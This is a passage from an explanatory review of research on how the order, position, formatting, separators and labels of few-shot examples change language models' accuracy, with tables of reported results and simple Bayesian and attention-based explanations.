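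These percentages make the search look more effective than it was, since an average order often scores close to the best one. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 65.8% with an average order, 66.9% with the chosen one and 69.6% with the best, so the search achieved less than a third of the possible gain. It worked better for Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 58.9%, 61.3% and 62.5% respectively. On DBPedia, Gemma 7B was slightly less accurate with the chosen order (83.8%) than with an average one (84.7%). A search seems most worthwhile when typical orders fail badly, as they did for Llama 3 8B on DBPedia, where the chosen order produced the largest gain, from 32.6% to 63.7%.

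Li and colleagues also applied the best order for GSM8K to the harder MATH dataset, and vice versa. Over nine models, accuracy on GSM8K averaged 40.0% with the order taken from MATH, the same as with a random order, and 43.9% with GSM8K's own best order. This isn't surprising, because the two datasets contain different problems. Only a rule such as "put the alphabetically third example first" carries over, and it has nothing to do with the content of the examples. A more useful test would keep the examples and change the model, as Lu and colleagues did. Their results suggest that a developer who switches to a new model should repeat the search.

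### Moving the whole block

Cobbina and Zhou moved a block of five examples between four places in the prompt, keeping the order of the examples fixed. They tested ten openly available models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, all compressed to 4 bits per weight. Many models did much worse when the examples came after the query, which was the study's clearest result. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each.

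| MMLU accuracy (%) | Start of system prompt | End of system prompt | Start of user message | After the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 68.9 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3 3B | 59 | 58 | 57 | 23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79 | 77 | 81 | 77 |
| Qwen 72B | 83 | 83 | 81 | 82 |
| Cohere 8B | 94 | 92 | 93 | 5 |

Random guessing would score about 25%, so a loss of knowledge or of help from the examples can't explain Cohere 8B's 5%. The model must have produced something other than an answer to the question. This arrangement puts the solved examples at the end of the prompt, and the model may have responded to those. The template also adds "Answer this question" before the query, so position isn't the only thing that changes. Cohere 8B's other scores are suspicious too, since an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to beat Qwen 72B by about 10 points.

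Cobbina and Zhou report gains of up to 6 points in their abstract, and shifts of up to 20 and up to 50 points in their introduction. None of these figures matches the tables, where Cohere 8B loses 89 points. The results for individual models, excluding those below chance, are a better guide to how much position matters.

Average MMLU scores for the three positions before the query are within a point of each other, and the differences are not statistically significant. Individual models can still vary with position. Mistral 8x7B answered 66% of the science questions in the ARC benchmark correctly with the examples at the start of the system prompt and 80% with them at its end. No position was best for every model and task. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, every model scored between 29% and 36% wherever the examples were. Guessing among the three possible labels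 would give roughly the same score, so these results don't show much about position.

The GSM8K results are harder to interpret because moving the examples from before the query to after it hurt the smallest Llama model's performance and helped the largest's.

| GSM8K score (F1) | Start of system prompt | End of system prompt | Start of user message | After the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 34.8 | 33.7 | 36.5 | 11.5 |
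| Llama 3 8B | 38.5 | 40.1 | 39.7 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen 72B | 45.6 | 45.7 | 46.0 | 47.0 |

Qwen 72B is just as large as Llama 3 70B but scored nearly the same wherever the examples were placed, so the results don't show that large models in general do better with examples after the query. The odd result is Llama 3 70B's score of 6 to 12 with the examples first, far below that of the 3B model. The scores are F1, which for text answers measures word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct solution in an unexpected format could score badly. The results table gives no exact-match scores for GSM8K. Moving the examples did change Llama 3 70B's outputs, but the reversal doesn't show that the model became better at arithmetic.

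A test on summaries of book chapters gives some support to the idea that position affects large models differently from small ones, although all the scores were low. Each prompt was about 23,000 tokens long, and quality was again measured by overlap with a reference. Qwen 72B scored 0.169 with the examples after the query and at most 0.120 with them before it. Llama 3 70B scored 0.134 with the examples after the query and at most 0.091 with them before it. Llama 3 3B and 8B did better with the examples first.

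For news summaries, Cobbina and Zhou report that nearly 100% of the outputs changed when the examples moved to the end, even with the largest models. That figure overstates the instability, because ordinary rewording can easily shift a summary's overlap score by more than their threshold of 0.05. On the CNN/DailyMail news dataset, Llama 3 70B's average overlap score was 0.26 in all four positions. The average for Llama 3 3B fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which does suggest worse summaries.

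The safest choice is to put the examples before the query and to test on the model in use whether they work better in the system prompt or the user message.

### Commercial models

In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested the commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They shuffled the items the models had to judge, not the demonstrations, so their results are only indirect evidence about the order of examples. In one task, the models had to predict which of two answers to a question a person would prefer. Swapping the answers in 1,958 questions lowered GPT-4o's F1 score (here a measure of correct choices) from 0.53 to 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.56 to 0.51.

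Putting one example of each possible verdict in the prompt didn't remove the effect. GPT-4o's score still fell from 0.54 to 0.52, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.55 to 0.48. On a simpler task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, swapping the sentences changed the scores by at most 0.02. Guan and colleagues suggest that longer inputs make models more sensitive to order, although the tasks with longer inputs were also harder in other ways.

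Li and colleagues left out the full-size GPT-5 and the Claude models because of cost. GPT-5 nano is the newest commercial model in their experiments on the order of demonstrations, and most of the other models are small. Their figures may not apply to the strongest models of 2026, so developers who use those models should measure order sensitivity directly.

### Why an ideal learner would ignore order

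Someone who learns to sort reviews from four labelled examples would normally treat each example as a separate piece of evidence about what the labels mean. Let $h$ be a rule that the examples might illustrate, such as "judge the review", and let $d_1, \dots, d_k$ be the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are independent of one another once the rule is known, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(h \mid d_1, \dots, d_k) \propto P(h) \times P(d_1 \mid h) \times P(d_2 \mid h) \times \dots \times P(d_k \mid h)$$

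The left-hand side is the probability of the rule after seeing the examples, and $P(h)$ is its probability before. The right-hand side is a product, so the order of the examples makes no difference. If the four reviews favour "judge the review" over some rival rule by factors of 2, 3, 2 and 5, the combined factor is 60 in any order. A learner that updated this way would give the same answer for all 24 arrangements, so the 35-point gap Lu and colleagues found is a large departure from that ideal.

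Order can carry information, so Guan and colleagues go too far in calling order independence a necessary requirement for reasoning as a general principle. For example, putting both positive reviews first in the sentiment prompt excludes the unintended rule "switch the label every time". Under that rule, each label depends on the one before, so the examples are no longer independent and the simple product doesn't apply. Order also matters in much ordinary text, such as recipes and arguments, so using it helps a model trained on such text to predict what comes next. In most few-shot prompts, though, the writer doesn't intend the order to mean anything, so any effect it has is unwanted.

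### How causal attention makes order matter

The models in these experiments are mostly decoder-only transformers, and their design makes it difficult to treat examples as an unordered set. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

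Here $v_j$ is the information from token $j$, $a_{ij}$ is its weight for token $i$, and $z_i$ is the resulting mixture. The weights for each token $i$ add up to 1. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which limits $z_i$ to information from token $i$ and earlier tokens. This suits a model that generates text from left to right, since later tokens don't exist yet.

Suppose the soup review comes first in the sentiment prompt and the zip review second. The model computes the vectors for the soup review without any information from the zip review, while the vectors for the zip review can include information about the soup. Swapping the reviews reverses this. At the last token before the answer, the model can use all the demonstrations in either order, but their vectors differ and it can't go back and update them. The model also encodes each token's position, which it needs to tell "dog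 bites man" from "man bites dog". This gives it another way to treat early and late examples differently.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured the mask's effect in a related setting. They gave 21 decoder-only models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, reading tests with a passage, a question and four options. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and options. The lower score was about the same as when Ok and Lee removed the passage entirely.

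Ok and Lee found evidence against two other explanations. One was that the models had seen the passage-first format more often in training. But the gap was nearly the same in nine models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, and adding up to five demonstrations in the passage-last format raised accuracy by only 3.1%. The other was that the models forgot the options by the end of the passage. But when asked to repeat the options, they did so about as accurately, or more so, with the passage last.

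The causal mask explains the gap better. When the passage comes last, the model computes the vectors for the options without any information from it. The model can compare the two only at the last step, just before the answer. To test this, Ok and Lee changed which information the model could use when computing the options' vectors.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.3% |
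| The same, with attention from the options to the passage blocked | 42.5% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5% |
| The same, with option vectors copied from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
| The same, with the options repeated after the passage | 62.8% |

Copying the vectors and repeating the options both recovered part of the loss, as the explanation predicts. Blocking attention is a less convincing simulation of the passage-last order, because it reduced accuracy far below 54.5%. The models weren't trained with this block, so it may have disrupted them in other ways. When Ok and Lee let the models write out their reasoning before answering, the gap between the two arrangements fell from 14.7 to 7.5 points. The reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so it can use both the passage and the options.

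Models without a causal mask had much smaller gaps. The gap was 2.3 points for Flan-T5, which reads the whole prompt in both directions before it answers, and close to zero for BERT and two similar models. But these are older models with different training, and Ok and Lee had to score them differently, so the mask isn't the only difference.

Ok and Lee didn't rearrange demonstrations, but the same reasoning applies to Cobbina and Zhou's results. If the demonstrations come after the query, the model computes the query's vectors without information from them. This may be why accuracy on MMLU often fell. It might also help explain why several larger models coped well on GSM8K, because the instructions for that task allowed them to explain their reasoning, while those for the other seven tasks forbade it. It doesn't explain why some models also coped on MMLU, or why Llama 3 70B did so badly on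 GSM8K with the demonstrations first.

### The first and last examples

Causal attention explains why order can matter but not which positions matter most. Besides recency bias, models could have a primacy bias, where the earliest demonstrations have more influence. *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2025) found signs of both, with primacy bias usually stronger.

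Pham and colleagues put five demonstrations in all 120 orders and recorded the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. Similar vectors tend to lead to similar predictions. Orders with the same first demonstration tended to have similar vectors, and orders with the same last demonstration did too, to a lesser degree. This held for several families of open models, on tasks from sentiment to arithmetic. They also calculated how much a small change to each part of the prompt would alter the final vector. The effect was largest at the start and end of the prompt and smallest in the middle.

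To find the cause, they trained small transformers from scratch with and without the causal mask and with and without information about position. The start of the prompt became especially influential only in models with the mask. One reason is that the first token is available to every later token, in every layer, while the last token is available only to itself. The strong influence of the end depended on how the model encoded position. In Qwen2.5 72B, 80% to 90% of the last token's attention went to the first token in the early layers. In the final layers, the last token's attention to itself rose to 10–20%.

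Pham and colleagues also prove, under simplified conditions, that the mask makes prompts with the same beginning end up with similar vectors. In this setting, all the vectors in a prompt move closer together with each layer. The mask prevents later text from affecting the first token, so two prompts that start with the same token converge on the same point. However, the proof concerns the first token, not the first demonstration. The sentiment prompt starts with the same instruction in every order, so the proof implies that all 24 orders should converge. It may help to explain why the start of a prompt is influential, but it doesn't explain why prompts with different first demonstrations form separate groups.

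In another of their experiments, the model had to reverse a string of three letters. The prompt held four demonstrations from a pool of six, which allows 360 combinations of selection and order. With Llama 2 7B, 98.5% of the queries were answered correctly with at least one combination, but only 4.5% were answered correctly with every combination. So for about 94% of the queries, the model could get the answer right or wrong depending on the combination, and an unlucky or malicious choice could make it fail. These figures combine the effects of selection and order, and a person controlling the results this way would need to know the right answer and choose a new arrangement for every query.

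The influence of the first and last examples doesn't lead to a simple rule for arranging a prompt. If every model had the same recency bias, the same label sequences should have done well or badly across models, but Lu and colleagues found no such pattern. Their comparison was rough, though, because two positive and two negative labels can be arranged in only six sequences. A tester who can't try every order can at least make sure that each demonstration comes first in one order and last in another, which takes four orders for four demonstrations.

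### Interference from earlier examples

Early examples can also keep affecting the answer after the task has changed. This can happen when a long conversation moves from examples of one task to another, or when a developer forgets to delete old examples from the top of a file. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) studied this by training small transformers to predict numbers. Each example paired an input with the output of an unknown function. Some functions were linear and output a weighted sum of two input numbers, and others were quadratic and squared the numbers first.

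At test time, the model saw up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 examples of a quadratic one, and had to predict the next output of the quadratic function. Without the linear examples, three or more quadratic ones usually brought the error close to zero. Each additional linear example tended to increase the error. More quadratic examples reduced it again, but each one helped less than the one before. In the best-performing model, however, a few linear examples could reduce the error when the model had seen very few quadratic ones.

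Recovery also depended on the order of training. Models trained on linear functions first and quadratic functions afterwards recovered fastest from the switch. Models trained on both in random order recovered least, and those that moved from linear functions to a mixture were in between. However, the models that recovered fastest did much worse when the switch went from quadratic to linear, because they had partly forgotten the linear functions they learned first.

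The experiment shows that irrelevant examples interfere with later ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their order. A learner that ignored order and treated all the examples as coming from one function would also make larger errors as the number of linear examples grew. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to shuffle the same linear and quadratic examples together and compare the errors. The models' training also included no sequences that switched functions partway through, whereas large language models are trained on many texts that change subject. Rød and colleagues caution against applying their measurements to the largest commercial models. The sensible precaution for a developer is to delete examples of an old task instead of adding more examples of the new one to outweigh them.

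## Changing labels, separators and templates

A developer who never reorders the examples may still change the text around them, for instance to match another program's layout. Here is the soup review from the sentiment prompt in four templates with the same meaning.

```
Template A
Review: The soup was hot and the bread was fresh.
Sentiment: Positive

Template B
REVIEW: The soup was hot and the bread was fresh.
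SENTIMENT: Positive

Template C
Review - The soup was hot and the bread was fresh. || Sentiment - Positive

Template D
{"review": "The soup was hot and the bread was fresh.", "sentiment": "Positive"}
```

A person barely notices the difference, but the model receives four different sequences of tokens. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with its number in that list. Common words usually have their own entry, often with the preceding space included, while rarer strings take several entries. The lists differ between models, but a typical tokeniser might cut the end of each template roughly like this:

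| Template | Likely pieces at the end |
|---|---|
| A | `Sentiment`, `:`, ` Positive` |
| B | `S`, `ENT`, `IMENT`, `:`, ` Positive` |
| C | ` Sentiment`, ` -`, ` Positive` |
| D | ` "`, `sentiment`, `":`, ` "`, `Positive`, `"}` |

Each number selects a vector, and nothing in the model's design makes the vectors for "Sentiment" and "SENTIMENT" alike. The model has to learn from its training text that they mean the same thing. Template D also changes the label's token. The label follows a quotation mark, so the model has to predict "Positive" without a leading space instead of " Positive" with one. A stray space at the end of the query can cause the same switch.

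### Templates built by rule

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much spurious features, meaning formatting choices that shouldn't affect how anyone interprets the prompt, mattered for the models of that time. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules for building templates. Each field in a template has a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The rules can change the separators, the spacing between fields, the capitalization of field names and the numbering of answer options, but not the words, so "Passage:" may become "PASSAGE -" but not "Text:". The grammar also excludes some unnatural layouts, such as a line break after each field name but none between the fields.

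The researchers sampled ten templates for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, and kept the examples and their order fixed. The median spread between the best and worst template was 7.5 points. With about 1,000 questions per task, chance alone could produce roughly 3 of those points if scores on a fifth of the questions differ between templates. It can't explain the extreme cases, which reached 76 points for Llama 2 13B. These are some of the single changes that Sclar and colleagues list, each from a different task:

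| Change to the template | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the colon after each field name with a space | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after each double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Label two sentences [A] and [B] instead of [I] and [II] | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Change field names from capitals to lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Change field names to capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

The task in the first row has four categories, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 4.3% suggests that the model kept choosing a category that was rarely right. In the last two rows, capitals lowered accuracy in one task and raised it in another, so a general rule about capitals would fail.

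Most single changes had a much smaller effect. When the researchers compared the start of the model's written answer with the expected label, 24% of single changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When they instead checked which valid label the model gave the highest probability, only 11% did. The scoring method therefore affects how sensitive a model appears, and this became the main objection to this research.

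Sclar and colleagues also tested whether a developer could improve a template step by step. They made two single changes in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, the rate expected if the three scores were in random order. Knowing that a template is one change away from a good one therefore does little to help predict its accuracy.

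Testing hundreds of templates in full would be expensive, so the researchers wrote FormatSpread, a program that concentrates on the likely extremes. It keeps a count for each template $i$ of the questions tried, $N_i$, and the correct answers, $S_i$. In each round it draws a plausible accuracy for every template:

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\ \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$$

The Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a proportion, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ express what the tester expects before seeing any results. The program tests the template with the highest draw on a few more questions, updates its counts and repeats. Draws vary widely for templates with few results, so the program still tests them sometimes. It uses half its budget to find the best template and half to find the worst. With 320 templates and 51,200 answers, this method came within 1 point of the true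 spread, while dividing the questions equally among the templates came within 4 points.

Sclar and colleagues tested 320 templates per task and found a median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for Llama 2 70B. They scored the two models differently, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of template could also change which model scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B led by at least 2 points with one template, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points with another template.

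In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) compared four prompt layouts on four GPT models: plain text, Markdown (which marks headings and lists with simple symbols), and the data formats YAML and JSON. They conclude that format affects GPT-4 less than its predecessor, but a GPT-4 model had the widest gap between formats. On the HumanEval programming problems, GPT-4-32k scored 76.2 with its best format and 21.95 with its worst.

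### One character between examples

In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between examples. They tried a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge.

| Model | Best on MMLU | Worst on MMLU | MMLU spread | ARC spread | CommonsenseQA spread |
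|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% (!) | 40.1% ($) | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

(The paper's summary gives "#" as Qwen's worst separator on MMLU, but its full results show a lower score for "$".)

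MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance can't explain these differences. ARC has fewer than 1,200, so its smallest spreads could be mostly noise. Some of the large spreads come from a single bad or good separator. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored 65% with a question mark and at least 79% with every other character. On ARC, it scored 70% with a line break and between 59% and 62% with the rest.

The paper also claims that changing the separator can put any model in the lead. This is true if each model gets a different separator. When the three smaller models all use the same separator, Qwen comes first with 25 separators in the full MMLU results, Gemma with 5 and Llama with none. Few evaluators would give competing models different separators by accident, but one who wanted to favour a model could do it deliberately.

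GPT-4o's MMLU scores ranged from 33.0% with a question mark as the separator to 78.6% with "@". But 27 of the 30 separators scored between 65% and 79%, and the low scores may partly reflect how the researchers extracted the answers. GPT-4o had to write its answers out, and the standard extraction program failed, so Su and colleagues wrote a replacement. If the question mark made GPT-4o phrase its answers in a way the new program missed, correct answers would count as wrong.

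Su and colleagues recommend line breaks and exclamation marks, which did well with the open models. For GPT-4o, however, the exclamation mark was the third-worst separator, and the line break was below average. Line breaks are still a sensible first choice because they are common in training text. They made up 67% of the separators the researchers counted in one public set of training conversations.

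To explore why the separator matters, Su and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of keys and values and asked for the value of one key. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The right key had a 25% higher "attention score" with line breaks than with spaces. However, the scores were calculated by removing parts of the input and measuring the effect on the output. The higher score therefore means that the output depended more on the right key, which one would expect when more answers are right. It doesn't explain how the line break caused this.

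Stating the separator in the instruction raised average accuracy in every case, by 1.5 to 27.9 points. But the spread between separators grew in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, so the full results give only mixed support to Su and colleagues' claim that this makes models more robust. For Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, average accuracy nearly doubled from 30% to 58%, while the spread rose from 29 to 46 points. A developer who states the separator would still need to choose it carefully.

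One result in the appendix suggests that such large effects aren't inevitable. After ordinary fine-tuning on public conversations, Llama 3.2 3B scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU with all 30 separators, which is higher than the larger Llama 3.1 8B's best score. Su and colleagues give no results for the 3B model before this training, so the cause could be the training, the model or some difference in the test.

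*LLM Processes* (2024) tested how well models predicted numbers from pairs of example values, and found that most formats performed about equally well. The worst format had no separator between pairs. That result is easier to explain than the difference between "&" and "!", because without a separator the model has to infer where each example ends.

### What the labels contribute

Labels carry more information than separators, since they show both which answers are possible and which answer belongs to which input. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tried to measure these contributions separately in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, mostly with 16 examples per prompt. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same set, scores usually fell by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on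 classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

Other changes lowered scores more. When models chose answers in the ordinary way, replacing the label set with random English words reduced scores by another 5 to 16 points. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source reduced them by 3 to 16 points in most of the tests. Min and colleagues conclude that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format.

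Random labels are a mild test when there are only two to choose from, because about half will be right by chance. Min and colleagues therefore also tested examples in which every label was wrong, using two models with at most 6 billion parameters. In three of the four comparisons, these examples produced 92% to 100% of the improvement that correctly labeled examples did. In the fourth, a classification test with GPT-J, performance fell by nearly 10%.

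Later work found larger effects from changing labels. Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, re-examined this kind of experiment and found that correct labels did matter in some settings. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, compared models of different sizes on examples with consistently reversed labels, so that good reviews were "negative" and bad ones "positive". Small models mostly kept using the words in their normal sense. Large models could follow the reversed labels, and were also better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar".

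These results fit together if a model combines what the label words normally mean with evidence from the examples. Bayes' rule gives a simple version. Suppose there are two possible rules, one that uses the labels normally and one that reverses them. Let $c$ be the number of examples with normal labels and $w$ the number with reversed ones, and suppose each example favours the rule it fits by a factor of $r$. Then

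$$\frac{P(\text{normal} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{reversed} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{normal})}{P(\text{reversed})} \times r^{\,c-w}$$

As a made-up example, let the normal rule start out 1,000 times more probable.

| Four examples | Weak use of each example ($r = 3$) | Strong use of each example ($r = 20$) |
|---|---|---|
| Two normal, two reversed | 1,000 to 1 for normal | 1,000 to 1 for normal |
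| All reversed | 12 to 1 for normal | 160 to 1 for reversed |

Random labels tend to cancel out, so the model relies on the usual meaning of the words and loses little accuracy. Consistently reversed labels reinforce each other, so a large model adopts the reversed meanings, but a small model learns too little from each example to switch. Labels such as "foo" and "bar" have no usual meaning, so the model has to learn what they stand for from the example pairs.

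The same reasoning predicts that enough reversed examples will outweigh the labels' normal meanings, even if each example is only weak evidence. That fits *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), which filled the available context of Llama and Falcon models with examples and found that reversing the labels usually made performance significantly worse. Wei and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions strengthened their ability to learn from the pairs, but strengthened their reliance on normal meanings more. The formula is only a sketch because it ignores the order of examples, which also affects real models.

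A developer therefore can't assume a mislabelled example is harmless. One mistake among many correct labels may have little effect, but a systematic error, such as swapping two label columns in a spreadsheet, could reverse a capable model's answers. Unlike codes such as "L1" and "L2", familiar label words offer some protection against occasional mistakes.

### Headings that need not make sense

Layout can also help when its words are nonsense. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Might Not Care What You Are Saying*, asked two models with about 7 billion parameters each to translate between English and German, French or Russian. Each prompt had four example translations. In one version, a heading labelled the first two examples as having similar words to the new sentence, and a second heading labelled the other two as having similar syntax. The prompt also ended with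 an explicit request to translate the sentence.

These additions improved the translations in most cases, even when the headings were false or contained random nouns, as in "examples with similar nobody". In one of the comparisons with the Alpaca model, the random nouns produced the largest gain. Removing one or both headings usually reduced the improvement. Tang and colleagues then tested the random-noun version on nine sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, using GPT-3.5 and other models, and report promising results.

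The headings may help the model identify where the examples begin and end and where the real task starts. If so, a developer who adds a carefully worded description and sees an improvement can't credit the wording without also testing a heading with no useful meaning. The translation models were old and small, though, so their results don't show that current models ignore descriptions.

### Wrong answers or wrong scoring

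The main objection to this literature is that changing the format may alter how a model expresses its answer, so a rigid scoring program may reject correct answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 templates per benchmark. Where possible, they scored the answers in two ways. One used fixed rules, such as looking for an answer in a set form or comparing the probabilities of the answer options. In the other, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and judged whether the reply was correct.

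Fixed rules for scoring answers can fail on some multiple-choice templates. One template asks the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A good reply then starts with "I", so comparing the probabilities of the options as the first word reveals little about which one the model would choose.

On ARC, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% under the fixed rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range with Gemini as 17 points, which must be a mistake, because 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can differ by at most about 2.5 points.) The standard deviation also fell for an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, from 14.1 to 1.8 points.

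Model rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated the average correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order under every template.

| Benchmark | Fixed rules, four open models | Gemini as judge, same four models | Gemini as judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
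| GPQA Diamond (harder science questions) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle column gives the fair comparison. The last column looks better partly because it adds three commercial models, and changing the template is unlikely to reverse a wide gap between strong and weak models. On GPQA Diamond, the ranking of the four open models still depended considerably on the template. On the MATH benchmark, scoring with fixed rules that recognised equivalent formulas gave almost the same stability as scoring with Gemini (0.96 for both), so good scoring doesn't require a language model.

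To check Gemini's verdicts, three students marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with Gemini's on most benchmarks. But only 73% of the questions had the same verdict under every template, including those the model always got wrong. On GPQA Diamond only 52% did, so almost half of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. This looks more like the pattern of steady accuracy and changing answers that Dutta and colleagues found in compressed models than evidence that templates barely affect correctness, as Hua and colleagues conclude. Without reruns of an unchanged template, it isn't clear how much of the change is ordinary noise.

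The objection applies to the earlier studies to different degrees. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of the valid labels, and so did Su and colleagues for their open models. This is more reasonable in a few-shot prompt than in Hua and colleagues' prompts, because every example ends with a bare label and the model should continue in the same way. However, Su and colleagues put the examples and the question together in a user message. A chat model may start its reply with "The answer is", and the probabilities at its first word may then be a poor guide to its choice. The separator effects they found could be much smaller if full replies were scored.

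Hua and colleagues didn't test separators either. Most of their templates reworded the instruction or the answer options, and only MATH used examples, which they changed along with the template. It therefore remains uncertain how much separators affect the written answers of current models. A tester can measure the effect for one prompt by saving the full replies and scoring them both strictly and by meaning. If only the strict score drops, the answers are as accurate as before but no longer in the expected form. Someone measuring knowledge can treat that as an artefact, but it is a real failure for the shop if its software reads only "Positive" or "Negative".

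### The same changes with people

Some wording changes should alter the answers because they change what the question means. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open models the same altered instructions for two tasks, rating how offensive a text was and naming the emotion in it. The prompts contained no examples, so the study concerns instructions and label lists. For each text, ten people answered under each version of the instructions, and each person saw only one version per task. The models answered 100 times.

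The researchers measured the difference between two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average difference from the original instructions was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models. The higher average doesn't show that people were more sensitive, because ten answers give a much rougher estimate of the distribution than 100. The variation between changes is more informative. For people, the difference was close to 0.3 for nearly every change (a standard deviation of 0.03), while for the models it depended heavily on the change (0.14).

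People's answers shifted significantly for eight of the 18 altered instructions. New sets of labels had the clearest effect, as they did for the models. Li, Papay and Klinger conclude that people are less affected than models by typing errors and by reversing the list of labels. But reversing the list significantly changed people's ratings of offensiveness, and errors in the labels changed their choice of emotions.

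The tests treated all answers as independent, although each person rated about 20 texts and different people saw different versions. Some of the shifts could therefore reflect differences between the groups of people. A second group given the original instructions would have shown how much two groups differ when the instructions are the same, just as rerunning an unchanged prompt shows how much a model's answers vary.

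If people also answer differently when "offensive" is changed to "rude", a model that does the same may be responding to the meaning of the words. That explanation is harder to apply to a change in a colon or a line break. The study found that adding or replacing punctuation usually had little effect on the models, but it didn't test those changes on people.

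## How examples change tone and persona

Developers often include examples to set a model's tone, whereas a change in its answer caused by a line break is almost always unwanted. A library that wants short, friendly replies from its chatbot can write a few for the model to follow. However, the model may pick up more than the developer intended, such as an opinion expressed in one of the examples, or a whole character.

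### Style, attitude and persona

Surface style is the length, formality and wording of an answer. Attitude is the view the answer expresses of its subject, such as approval or distrust. A persona also affects answers to questions unrelated to the examples.

In this invented example, the library's developer puts two worked answers in the prompt. The plain version answers "Can I renew a book online?" with "Yes, on the account page", and "Is there a printer?" with "Yes, on the first floor". In the other version, a retired sea captain gives the same facts as "Aye, on the account page, though I'd sooner trust a gull than a computer" and "On the first floor, if the blasted machine is in the mood". The model then gets three new questions.

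| New question | After the plain examples | After the captain's examples | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do you open on Saturday? | At ten. | Ten o'clock, sailor, and not a minute before. | Surface style |
| Are computers reliable? Answer yes or no. | Yes | No | Attitude |
| Would you rather sail or fly? Answer in one word. | Fly | Sail | Persona |

The second question leaves no room for style, so a bare "No" must come from the captain's distrust of computers. Neither example mentions travel, so "Sail" suggests that the model has inferred a character and is answering as him. A model might instead copy "aye" and "sailor" but still answer "Yes" and "Fly", or drop the nautical words and keep the distrust. A tester who reads only the answers about opening hours would miss the distrust, and a visitor who asks whether the online catalogue is reliable might get a strange reply.

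Replacing plain answers with the captain's changes the content of the examples. Their number, order and format are the same in both versions.

### Examples as evidence for a persona

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for how the number of examples affects a persona. The formula treats the persona as a hypothesis about who is speaking and each example as evidence for it. It uses Bayes' rule in the same way that helped to explain reversed labels, but the two hypotheses are now the persona and any behaviour that doesn't fit it.

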